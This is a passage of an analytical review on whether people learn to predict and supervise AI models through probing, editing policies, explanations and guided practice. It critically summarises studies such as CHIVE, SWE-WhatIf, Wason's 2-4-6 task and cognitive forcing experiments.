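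In four of the five groups, the teammate followed a decision tree. For example, a tree might test whether the teammate is holding an onion, and then tell it to put the onion on the counter or fetch one. Each group had ten people:

- The editing group could add or remove tests and change actions between rounds, without a time limit.
- The retraining group saw a new tree after each round, because the AI retrained itself for five minutes using data from recent play.
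- The viewing group saw a tree that never changed.
- The hidden-tree group had the same teammate as the viewing group but never saw its tree.
- The neural-network group had a teammate whose policy people could neither read nor edit.

In the kitchen without a barrier, people who could edit the tree improved their scores significantly over the rounds and had higher best scores than people who could only view it. The retraining group also improved. Viewing the tree gave no detectable benefit over not seeing it. In the kitchen with a barrier, no group improved significantly, and editing gave no significant advantage over viewing.

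The neural-network group did significantly better than every other group in the kitchen with the barrier. In the other kitchen, it did not differ significantly from the editing group, but ten people per group is too few to conclude that the two groups did equally well.

The neural network also started with a better policy. With simulated partners, it had averaged 403 points to the tree's 315 in the kitchen with the barrier, and 295 to 171 in the one without. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having an unreadable teammate from that of having a more capable one. In the kitchen without a barrier, every group stayed well below the 408 points that two simple scripted cooks scored by sharing ingredients.

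Editing can also improve the agent itself, which exploring alone can't do. A player who replaces a bad rule gets a better teammate, even if she could not have predicted what the old one would do. Paleja and colleagues did not test people's understanding, so the higher scores may have come from better policies, better mental models or both. Each edit gave players a chance to learn, because they could see its effect in the next round.

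The lack of benefit from viewing the trees is weak evidence against readable policies in general, because the original trees had only two and three endpoints and people may have had little to learn from them. Usability ratings for the editing tool averaged 58 out of 100 and ranged from below 35 to above 75. In the kitchen without a barrier, people who knew decision trees well improved more over the rounds.

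### Rehearsing with agents built on language models

A user can supervise an agent built on a language model by checking its actions one at a time, though the agent has no small tree that she could read or edit. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), the agent shows its next action, such as creating an alarm, and the user can approve it, give feedback so that the agent proposes another, or specify the action herself. She can stop a bad step only if she can tell what it would lead to.

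*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes showing users several simulated futures before they commit to a step. In its example, an agent wants to book a flight with a one-hour connection. The preview shows a 30% risk of delay and a later flight that costs $50 more without that risk. For a user who cares only about expected cost, the later flight is worth it if a delay would cost her more than about $167, since 30% of $167 is about $50.

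That calculation depends on the 30% figure being accurate. If the true risk were 5%, a delay would have to cost more than 1,000 dollars to justify the later flight. He and Lim warn that language models may invent details, leave out important dependencies or make their simulated futures too optimistic. Comparing many futures may also overload users. Their paper is a proposal and includes no experiment.

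Other recent simulations use language models to stand in for people. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) lets policymakers intervene in simulated social scenarios and compare the outcomes. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 researchers rehearsed interviews with simulated participants to improve their plans for interviewing real ones. Neither system was designed to help users predict or supervise an AI agent.

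Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) come closer to testing that in *SWE-WhatIf*. They asked 16 people who use coding agents (AI systems that write and change software on a user's instructions) to provide a recording of one of their own sessions. Language models used each recording to build a simulated user with the same goals, standards and reasons for making requests. Three coding agents then each redid part of the session with this simulated user, for up to three turns. Participants predicted how the agents would rank, read the replays without knowing which agent had produced each one, and then ranked the agents again.

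After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 participants changed their ranking and 10 changed their first choice. These numbers are close to chance. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so if people had ranked the anonymous agents at random, about 13 would have changed their ranking and about 11 their first choice. Participants' predictions may have been poor, or three turns may have been too few to rank the agents reliably.

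On average, people ranked the smaller models higher than they had predicted. Twelve of the 16 participants concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. Fifteen agreed that the replays had taught them something new about the agents, but this is self-reported. Kim and colleagues had no control group and did not check whether the new rankings were more accurate, for example by having participants do further work with each agent.

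The replays also depend on how well the simulated user imitates the real one. Participants said 49% of its replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. In a separate test on 89 recorded sessions, about half of the replays included at least one request for extra work that the real user had never made. The simulated user also misses problems that the recording gives it no reason to react to. For example, if the user never mentioned comments in the original session, the simulated user won't object when an agent fills the code with them, even if the real user would have.

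## Can people learn to predict a language model by probing it?

An applicant who probes the bank's formula can change only two fields, and the same application always gets the same score. A language model accepts any text and may answer the same text differently each time, so a few probes reveal much less about it. Most experiments on predicting language models measure only whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a reader predict its answer to another question. The reader doesn't choose either question, so these experiments don't test probing.

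### Why one answer is weak evidence

The applicant could recover the bank's formula from three reruns because they knew it was a weighted sum of two figures. A prompt has no fixed list of features, and nobody knows a simple rule that connects a prompt to its answer, so users have to guess which words matter. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

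Variation between runs can make a harmless change look important. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, and rewording the question doesn't change that rate. If a user tries each wording once, the two answers will differ 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 = 21% for "yes" then "no", and the same for "no" then "yes"). If she tries ten such rewordings once each, there is a 98% chance that at least one answer will differ from the original.

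A single comparison can also hide a real effect. If a rewording lowers the rate of "yes" from 70% to 30%, the answers to the two versions will still match 42% of the time.

A user can test whether two wordings differ in effect by running each many times and comparing the rates. With 10 runs of each, the rates for two equivalent wordings will be within about 40 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. This margin shrinks to 23 points with 30 runs and 13 points with 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 70% to 50%, a user needs about 90 runs of each wording, which is impractical in an ordinary chat window.

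Karvonen and colleagues automate the work with a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model searches them for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how each edit changes the rate of that behaviour. Another model judges how well the results support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user had asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent renamed the two inputs and counted the errors.

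| Names of the inputs | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

With 30 responses per row, the differences among the last five rows could easily be due to chance, but the first two rows clearly differ from the rest. The error depends mostly on the combination of names. Replacing either "max" or "min" alone removes most of the errors, so someone who tried only one of these changes would blame the word they replaced.

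A user who ran "max, min" once and "a, b" once would have had an 84% chance of seeing the error disappear. But the user couldn't have distinguished this large effect from chance with only those two runs.

A model's explanations of its own answers also vary between runs, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against treating a single run as definitive evidence of whether the explanations reflect the model's real reasons.

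### Predicting the answer to an altered question

Tests of counterfactual simulatability (how well someone can predict a system's outputs on altered inputs) use altered questions when the system is a language model. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give an example that shows the steps:

1. The researcher asks the model a question, such as "Do dolphins swim?"
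2. The model answers "yes".
3. It explains that all aquatic animals swim.
4. The researcher alters the question to "Do starfish swim?"
5. A reader predicts the model's answer. Given the explanation, she should expect "yes".
6. The researcher puts the altered question to the model and compares its answer with her prediction.

If the model answers "no", the explanation has misled her, even though the original answer was right. The test measures whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour, not whether the explanation is true. The reader also makes predictions without the explanation, as in the two-phase test described earlier.

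Variation between runs limits how high a reader can score. If the model answers the altered question with "yes" 70% of the time, even a reader who knows this rate and predicts "yes" will match a single recorded answer only 70% of the time.

Hong and Roth ran this test with 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The questions came from 50 originals, each altered in seven ways. Explanations made the volunteers much more confident but raised their overall accuracy by only two percentage points.

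| Alteration | Example | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?" | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| Changed assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
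| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama-3.3 | | 58% | 58% |

Each figure is based on 100 questions, so all the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. If we treat all 700 predictions in each phase as independent, the 95% interval for the overall effect runs from about −3 to +7 points. These results are therefore compatible with no improvement, although Hong and Roth write that explanations consistently improve people's predictions.

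Some participants' comments suggest that an explanation can help when it contains a criterion they can apply to the altered question. One read that the National School Lunch Program provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and used this to infer how the model would answer a question about how many students could count on lunch at school. Others relied on a detail that turned out not to matter. One participant changed a right prediction to a wrong one because the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

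### When the answer is a whole text

Nobody can predict a model's summary of a news article word for word, so Limpijankit and colleagues break each explanation into separate points and check how many of them hold for a new input. For example, if a model's explanation is that a summary should include the key event, and the next article is about the opening of the 2024 Paris Olympics, a reader should expect the summary to mention the opening ceremony.

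They measure precision, the share of expected points that appear in the new output, and generality, which is higher when an explanation applies to more varied inputs. Three students checked GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries, and another three checked its medical suggestions. The model explained itself either before answering, by reasoning step by step (chain of thought), or afterwards (post hoc).

| Task | Explanation | Precision | Generality |
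|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Medical suggestions | Chain of thought | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Medical suggestions | Post-hoc | 0.59 | 0.26 |

In Limpijankit and colleagues' experiment, students read a new news summary by the model and checked whether each point in the model's explanation appeared in it. The scores therefore measure how consistently the model follows its own explanations. The researchers conclude that explanations help people predict the summaries, but the students never made predictions. The study also had no comparison without explanations, and most people would expect a summary to include the key event without being told.

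The medical scores are also less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into points, and the students judged the split correct for 96% of the news explanations but only 57% of the medical ones. GPT-4 Turbo also had to write new inputs to which every point applied, and it succeeded for almost all of the news articles but only 52 of the 90 medical questions.

### Information about the model or about the task

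*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a later paper by the two researchers who wrote the yes/no study, compares two kinds of explanation. A feature attribution identifies the parts of the input that most influenced the answer, and a self-generated rationale is the model's own account of its answer. Three small language models answered questions about short encyclopedia passages. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, acted as the reader. It saw one question and answer, then predicted the small model's exact answer to another question about the same passage.

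The paper reports how much each explanation improved these predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence, rewritten more fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

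The more fluent version was much less useful than a simple template that quoted the sentence.

The large gain from chain of thought is harder to interpret. Seeing Llama-3's reasoning improved the reader's predictions of Llama-3's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent model.

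The paper's example of a successful prediction supports the same conclusion. The altered question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning already states that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so the reader can tell that the model will decline to answer. She learns hardly anything from this about how that model differs from others.

### Checking explanations by experiment

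CHIVE lets researchers test explanations on behaviour that occurs in real conversations. Karvonen and colleagues turned its experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by 15 points or less. They left out edits with effects in between, so the test cases are more clear-cut than those in everyday use.

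A strong model that saw only the original conversation already judged these claims well. For conversations with the model Qwen3-8B, it rated a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity did not improve this result.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried to train models to explain themselves, using CHIVE's findings as examples. Five other models, called simulators and ranging from weak to strong, read the explanations and judged new claims. Explanations written before the training didn't help any of the simulators. Those written afterwards helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest less accurate than when they had only the conversation. The trained models' explanations included confident, specific statements about which edits would change the models' behaviour,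 and these were often wrong. The strong simulators already predicted well, so wrong statements could lower their accuracy more.

Training models on a narrower task, answering "yes" or "no" to claims about their own behaviour, worked better, and the improvement extended to claims from new sources. But the trained models did only about as well as a strong outside model, and a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well. The results gave no sign that a model had special access to its own reasons.

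These results seem to conflict with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), in which explanations raised simulators' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks. Mayne and colleagues used classification decisions on structured tables, much like loan applications, while CHIVE selects for surprising behaviour in open conversations. Explanations may help simulators predict the first kind of behaviour but not the second.

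A user who can run the model can edit the prompt and see whether the answer changes, which is simpler than asking the model for its reasons. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and always chose *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs, about as often as it would have by picking two shows at random. The show's position in the list had therefore affected the choice, though the reasoning didn't mention it.

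### Can a model stand in for a human reader?

Testing explanations on models instead of people lets a study use thousands of questions, far more than a volunteer would answer. But how much an explanation helps a model is a poor guide to how much it would help a person.

Hong and Roth's study tested both people and model judges. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model judge by 30 to 32 percentage points on average and that of a stronger one by 15 or 16, compared with 2 for people. The comparison isn't exact, because people saw only GPT-4's explanations for a subset of the questions. The model judges also seem to have been allowed not to guess, so part of their gain may come from attempting more questions. On the questions that people answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

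If, as CHIVE's results suggest, the same explanation helps weak models and hurts strong ones, then whether it helps or hurts depends on the reader, and nobody has established which of these models people resemble. People may not resemble any of them, because they bring their own knowledge and expectations, tire of long texts, and may trust an explanation because it sounds plausible.

Language models acting as readers are more useful for limited questions. If such a reader predicts better with an explanation, the explanation must contain something useful, although it may concern the task rather than the model being explained. Language models can also check facts in a text. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the students in Limpijankit and colleagues' study about as well as the students agreed with one another on news summaries, and somewhat less on medical suggestions. But finding a point in a text is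 much easier than predicting what a model will write.

The largest change among Hong and Roth's volunteers was in their confidence. A study that uses a model in place of human readers cannot measure how an explanation affects people's confidence.

### What people infer from one answer

Someone who explores a language model without any explanation has to generalise from its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

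For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

When people did generalise, they sometimes expected models to be more consistent than they were. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions three footballers held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

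Such mistakes can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can answer arithmetic questions but no other mathematics. Another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits asks it only about arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. If she sees the second model solve advanced problems, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and uses it equally for all three topics, a third of its answers will be wrong.

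Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's estimates would match each model's real performance, for users who differed in how much they worried about mistakes. GPT-4 scored highest for people willing to use a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, but lowest for those who wanted to be 99% sure. This suggests that people are too confident about the most capable model when mistakes would be serious.

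The second result is weak. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, a small gap for a test with 500 pairs of questions. The estimates also came from BERT rather than from people, and all eight models are now old. BERT had been trained on thousands of human judgements, though, and was a better stand-in for people than the larger GPT-4, which was given only ten examples. On the scale from 0.5 to 1 described above, BERT scored 0.81 at predicting whether people would change their minds, and GPT-4 scored 0.64.

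The study is closer to ordinary use than the tests of explanations are, but participants saw only one answer per judgement and didn't choose the question. Vafa and colleagues did not establish how people combine several answers. The estimates are also about whether a model will answer correctly, not what its answer will be.

### Letting people choose

Almost all of this evidence comes from readers who did not choose the questions. In the coding-agent replays described earlier, the requests were modelled on people's own sessions, but software ran the new sessions. There is very little evidence about whether people learn to predict a language model by exploring it freely.

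Some interfaces let users experiment with a model and even change its internal state. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes an earlier dashboard that showed a chatbot's internal picture of its user, such as her demographic characteristics. Simple classifiers inferred this picture from the chatbot's internal activity. Users could also edit the picture, which researchers call steering. For example, if the dashboard showed that the chatbot took a user for a teenager, she could change this to an adult and see whether the answers changed.

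Unlike an ordinary what-if question, steering changes the model's internal activity instead of the prompt, so the result may not match what the model would do if the user gave her age. Extreme settings can also make the model less capable. Karny and colleagues report that the dashboard improved transparency and the user experience, but neither result shows that people predicted the chatbot better.

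Their own interface displays a chatbot's likely personality without letting users steer it. They asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its instructions, and 42 of them saw the display before they started chatting. To build it, the researchers had a model respond to instructions that called for a trait, such as empathy, and to instructions that called for its opposite. The difference between the model's average internal activity in the two cases gives a direction for that trait, written b. If a is the activity at the end of the participant's instructions, the score for the trait is

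s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The score measures how far the vector a points in the direction of the vector b, so a high score predicts that the chatbot will be empathetic. Karny and colleagues rescaled the scores and showed them on a circular chart, which participants could update by revising their instructions.

Before seeing the chart or chatting, participants rated how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Their ratings differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. They expected more empathy and honesty than the scores indicated, and less flattery. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but they compared the ratings with internal scores, not with what the chatbots said. They had checked those scores only against test instructions with known levels of each trait, and the match was weak for the tendency to make things up. Participants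 also used a different scale from the scores, so converting between the two may explain some of the gap. Still, on every trait, participants who gave higher ratings tended to have chatbots with higher scores.

People who saw the chart rated it as very helpful (6.0 out of 7). They also trusted their chatbot more than the control group did (5.6 compared with 5.1). This was the only significant difference among ten comparisons of people's ratings, and it was only just significant. The chart didn't make people feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. Nobody tested whether they had become better at it, because participants made no further predictions after chatting.

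Participants also explored little. They could revise their instructions as often as they liked during ten minutes of chatting, but in both groups they averaged only 1.6 versions and eight or nine messages. Several wrote that ten minutes was too short to get to know the chatbot and make changes.

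## Why can exploration mislead, and does guidance help?

Suppose a bank's model approves anyone with an income of at least 50 thousand or collateral (property the bank could claim if the borrower failed to repay) worth at least 100 thousand. An applicant has an income of 60 thousand and a house worth 120 thousand. On the what-if screen, she lowers her income to 30 thousand, and the model still approves her. She restores her income and removes the house, and the model approves her again. She concludes that neither her income nor her house matters. Both results were correct, but her conclusion is false, because the model would refuse her if she had an income of 30 thousand and no house.

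Other applicants who changed one thing at a time would reach other conclusions about the same model:

| Starting case | Change only the income | Change only the collateral | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, collateral | Approved | Approved | Neither matters |
| High income, no collateral | Refused | Approved | Only income matters |
| Low income, collateral | Approved | Refused | Only collateral matters |
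| Low income, no collateral | Approved | Approved | Either is enough |

Only the applicant who starts with neither gets the rule right, but if the model required both, she would conclude that neither matters.

Real models can combine such rules. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, quotes Mackie's definition of a cause, which fits these cases. A cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together produce the result, although it isn't enough by itself and another set could produce the same result. Suppose the bank approves applicants who have both a high income and a permanent job, and also approves anyone who has collateral. Income then makes no difference for an applicant who has neither a permanent job nor collateral, or for one who can offer a house as collateral. A user who tested only these two applicants would see no effect, even though income is one of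 the model's main criteria.

Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible applications, including 10 that differ from the original by one change, 45 by two and 120 by three. If a feature has a threshold, the user needs to test several values of it, because a small change may not reach the threshold. What she learns therefore depends heavily on the few combinations she tests.

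### How people choose what to test

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

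Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers increase by two, and one never announced a rule.

| Before the first announcement | Right (6 students) | Wrong (22 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sets tried | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Average share of sets that broke the real rule | 21% | 4% |
| Sets that conflicted with the student's own ideas, per set that fitted them | 1.79 | 0.24 |

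A student who believes that the numbers increase by two might try 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, as it is for every set that fits her idea, because all such sets also follow the real rule, which is that the numbers increase. Trying 6, 4, 2 doesn't help either, since she expects a no and gets one. To find her mistake, she has to try a set like 1, 2, 10, which breaks her rule but follows the real one.

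Students also found it hard to give up a rule. In 16 of 31 cases, after hearing that their rule was wrong, the next set of numbers they chose still fitted it. Some announced the same rule again in different words. One student first said that the middle number was the mean of the other two, and then that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two.

Wason designed the task so that students who tested only sets that fit their hypothesis would almost certainly fail. That strategy works better when a hypothesis is too broad. If the real rule were "increase by two" and a student believed it was "any increasing numbers", she could discover her error by testing 1, 2, 10, which fits her hypothesis but breaks the rule. Wason also asked students to use as few sets as possible, which may have encouraged them to stop early.

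A loan officer can make the same mistake with the bank's model. If she thinks it approves people because of their high incomes and tests only high earners, it will approve them all, and she won't find out that collateral matters. Badly chosen inputs may also help explain why what-if questions taught people so little in Lim and co-authors' 2009 experiment. People's prior concerns can also direct their attention, as when users of Liu and colleagues' console named age or race more often as an influence on their decisions.

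Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked six people to think aloud while exploring a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. The model was a random forest with 100 trees and seven features. A spreadsheet listed 16 loan requests and used colours to show how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Users could load another 16 requests or enter an invented one and see its prediction.

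Most of the six looked for cells with unusual colours, copied that request into the simulator and changed single values. They all noticed that features interacted, but often misjudged how much. One remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but had missed the influence of another feature. Some assumed that a feature's effect always runs in one direction, so if two children raised the risk, three would raise it further. When they found exceptions, they called the AI illogical instead of revising the assumption.

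The sample of requests could also mislead users. Chromik and colleagues chose four requests from each combination of predicted and actual outcome, so the model was wrong on half of the requests shown, although it was right on 83% of its validation data. The sample covered a wide range of cases but did not represent the model's usual performance.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after finding that people overrate their understanding of how everyday things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding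 again, they gave lower scores. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

When people rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it, that doesn't prove they have discovered a gap in their understanding of that item. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them and then rate all six again. In the second experiment, ratings fell by 0.36 points for the device people had explained and by 0.44 for the others. They also fell by 0.19 in a control group that had only copied out a description of a bedroom. Trying to explain something seems to make people more modest about their understanding in general, and part of the fall comes from answering twice.

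Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to their loan model. They supervised 40 people by video call, including the six who thought aloud, and ran a separate online study with 107 crowdworkers. Participants explored the spreadsheet for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, and took an eight-question test. For six questions, they predicted which of five risk bands the model would put a request in, and for the other two, they picked which of three requests had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Participants then saw their results next to the right answers. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage, and the online group also rated it after seeing predictions without explanations.

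| Average rating after | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group got 2.85 questions right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with about 1.9 for guessing. Ratings ended 0.87 points lower than after exploration in the supervised group and 1.11 points lower in the online group. These falls are much larger than the one Meyers and colleagues found in people who copied a text, so giving repeated ratings probably doesn't fully explain them. But the online group's ratings fell by only 0.14 points after writing, which was not significant and no larger than the fall in the copying group. Most online participants lowered their ratings only when they saw how badly they had done. The online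 group had explored for an average of 3.8 minutes, compared with 9.8 minutes in the supervised group.

The size of the illusion remains uncertain because the ratings and the test measured different things. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features. Someone could understand this and still put many requests in the wrong risk band. Participants may also have learned from their low scores that the test was hard.

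### Does interaction enlarge the illusion?

Everyone in these two studies had the same interactive spreadsheet, so the results can't show whether a static page would have produced a smaller illusion. Interactivity could make the illusion larger or smaller. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A user who has become quick with the sliders might make this mistake. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they already know information that they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. But surprising results from probes could make users less sure that they understand.

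To find out, a researcher could randomly assign people to an interactive or a static version with the same explanations and number of cases. After closing the interface, each participant would predict her score on a 20-question test and then take it. The illusion is the predicted score minus the actual score. Suppose the static group predicts 13 and gets 10, an illusion of three questions. If the interactive group gets 12, interaction has improved understanding, but its effect on the illusion depends on what that group predicted. A prediction of 16 would mean the illusion grew to four questions, while a prediction of 13 would mean it shrank to one.

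Self-ratings before and after the test would be a useful addition if a control group also rated itself twice without taking the test. Ratings alone can't settle the matter, because a seven-point rating and a test score are on different scales and can't be directly subtracted.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Some interfaces use cognitive forcing functions, which are meant to interrupt quick judgements at the moment of decision. In medicine, these include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions for AI advice with 199 people.

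Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. It suggested replacements and explained them by estimating how similar they tasted and how much carbohydrate they would save. Two groups of conditions differed in when this advice appeared:

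- In the simple conditions, people saw the advice and explanation immediately, in one case with a warning when the AI was uncertain.
- In the forcing conditions, people had to decide first and could then revise their answer, or wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

Each participant worked under two conditions, drawn at random from these plus a condition without AI and some exploratory designs. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

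| | No AI | Simple | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but did not significantly change overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing conditions still did much worse than people who had no AI. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time in the simple conditions and 67% in the forcing conditions. Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but it also made them resist correct advice, which mostly cancelled the gain. Both groups did worse than the AI would have done alone.

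The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first worked better than waiting. It also did not test whether people understood the AI better.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos write that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the evidence for this is mixed. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5), while differences in trust and in willingness to use the system were not significant. But participants who trusted the AI more or liked the system better tended to be less accurate when the AI was wrong. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 100 loan applications would also add 50 minutes to a loan officer's day.

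The benefit may also depend on the user. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups choose the ingredient to remove, raising accuracy from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% among the others. Participants also had to pick the best replacement. The share of decisions with both choices right rose from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait, but the change from 3% to 6% among the others was not significant.

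### Predictions, feedback and contrasting cases

For someone who wants to understand a model, predicting what the AI will say is a more relevant exercise than deciding on a meal before seeing its advice. A what-if screen could hide each result until the user has entered her prediction, so that she can't tell herself afterwards that she expected it.

The last stage of Chromik and colleagues' procedure comes closest to testing this. Participants predicted the model's outputs, then saw their errors and the explanation for each case. In the supervised group, 85% agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding, as did 69% of the online group, and their lower ratings of that understanding support this. But participants didn't take a second test, so the study doesn't show whether the feedback improved their predictions or calibration. In the house-price experiment by Röber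 and colleagues, showing people the model's estimate after each prediction had no detectable effect on their later predictions.

Feedback also can't correct a mistake that the test cases never expose. If every test applicant has both a high income and a house, the user who thinks neither matters will predict every approval correctly.

Software could instead suggest a contrasting case that would separate two ideas that both fit the results so far. For the applicant with an income of 60 and a house worth 120, this means removing both the income and the house. A search for a counterfactual explanation would find that change, because no smaller set of changes leads to a refusal. She might then wrongly infer that approval requires both, so the interface should also show her the two cases in which she keeps only one.

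The evidence for such suggestions is indirect. Diets picked by software helped players of the alien game, and Xuan and colleagues' assistant reduced misreadings of explanations. The prompts in He and colleagues' loan experiment, however, did not improve reliance. None of these experiments compared contrasting cases chosen by software with the same number chosen by the user.

### Guided practice with an AI partner

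People may also need help to start using an agent at all. Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, using a virtual-reality game in which players design train lines and try to prevent overcrowding. Players could ask an agent aloud to add stations, move trains and make other changes.

Eight volunteers received the same instructions and tutorial. Four of them then practised as they liked for two sessions. The other four had guided practice, in which an experimenter first told them which tasks to give the agent, and later had them use it every 30 seconds for an action they chose. In the four test sessions, all four guided volunteers used the agent, making about one request for every 12 actions of their own. Only one of the volunteers who had practised as they liked used it. If the type of practice made no difference, a split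 this favourable to guidance would still occur about 7% of the time.

Wu and colleagues found that guidance did not improve performance, measured by the number of passengers delivered. They then trained five more volunteers with guidance. All five used the agent, but this second study had no self-paced group for comparison.

A follow-up by Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, again found that guided practice led people to work with the agent more. This time, these teams also tended to score higher. An analysis done afterwards suggested that the agent's help mattered most at the most critical points in the game, so knowing when to ask for help may matter more than asking often.

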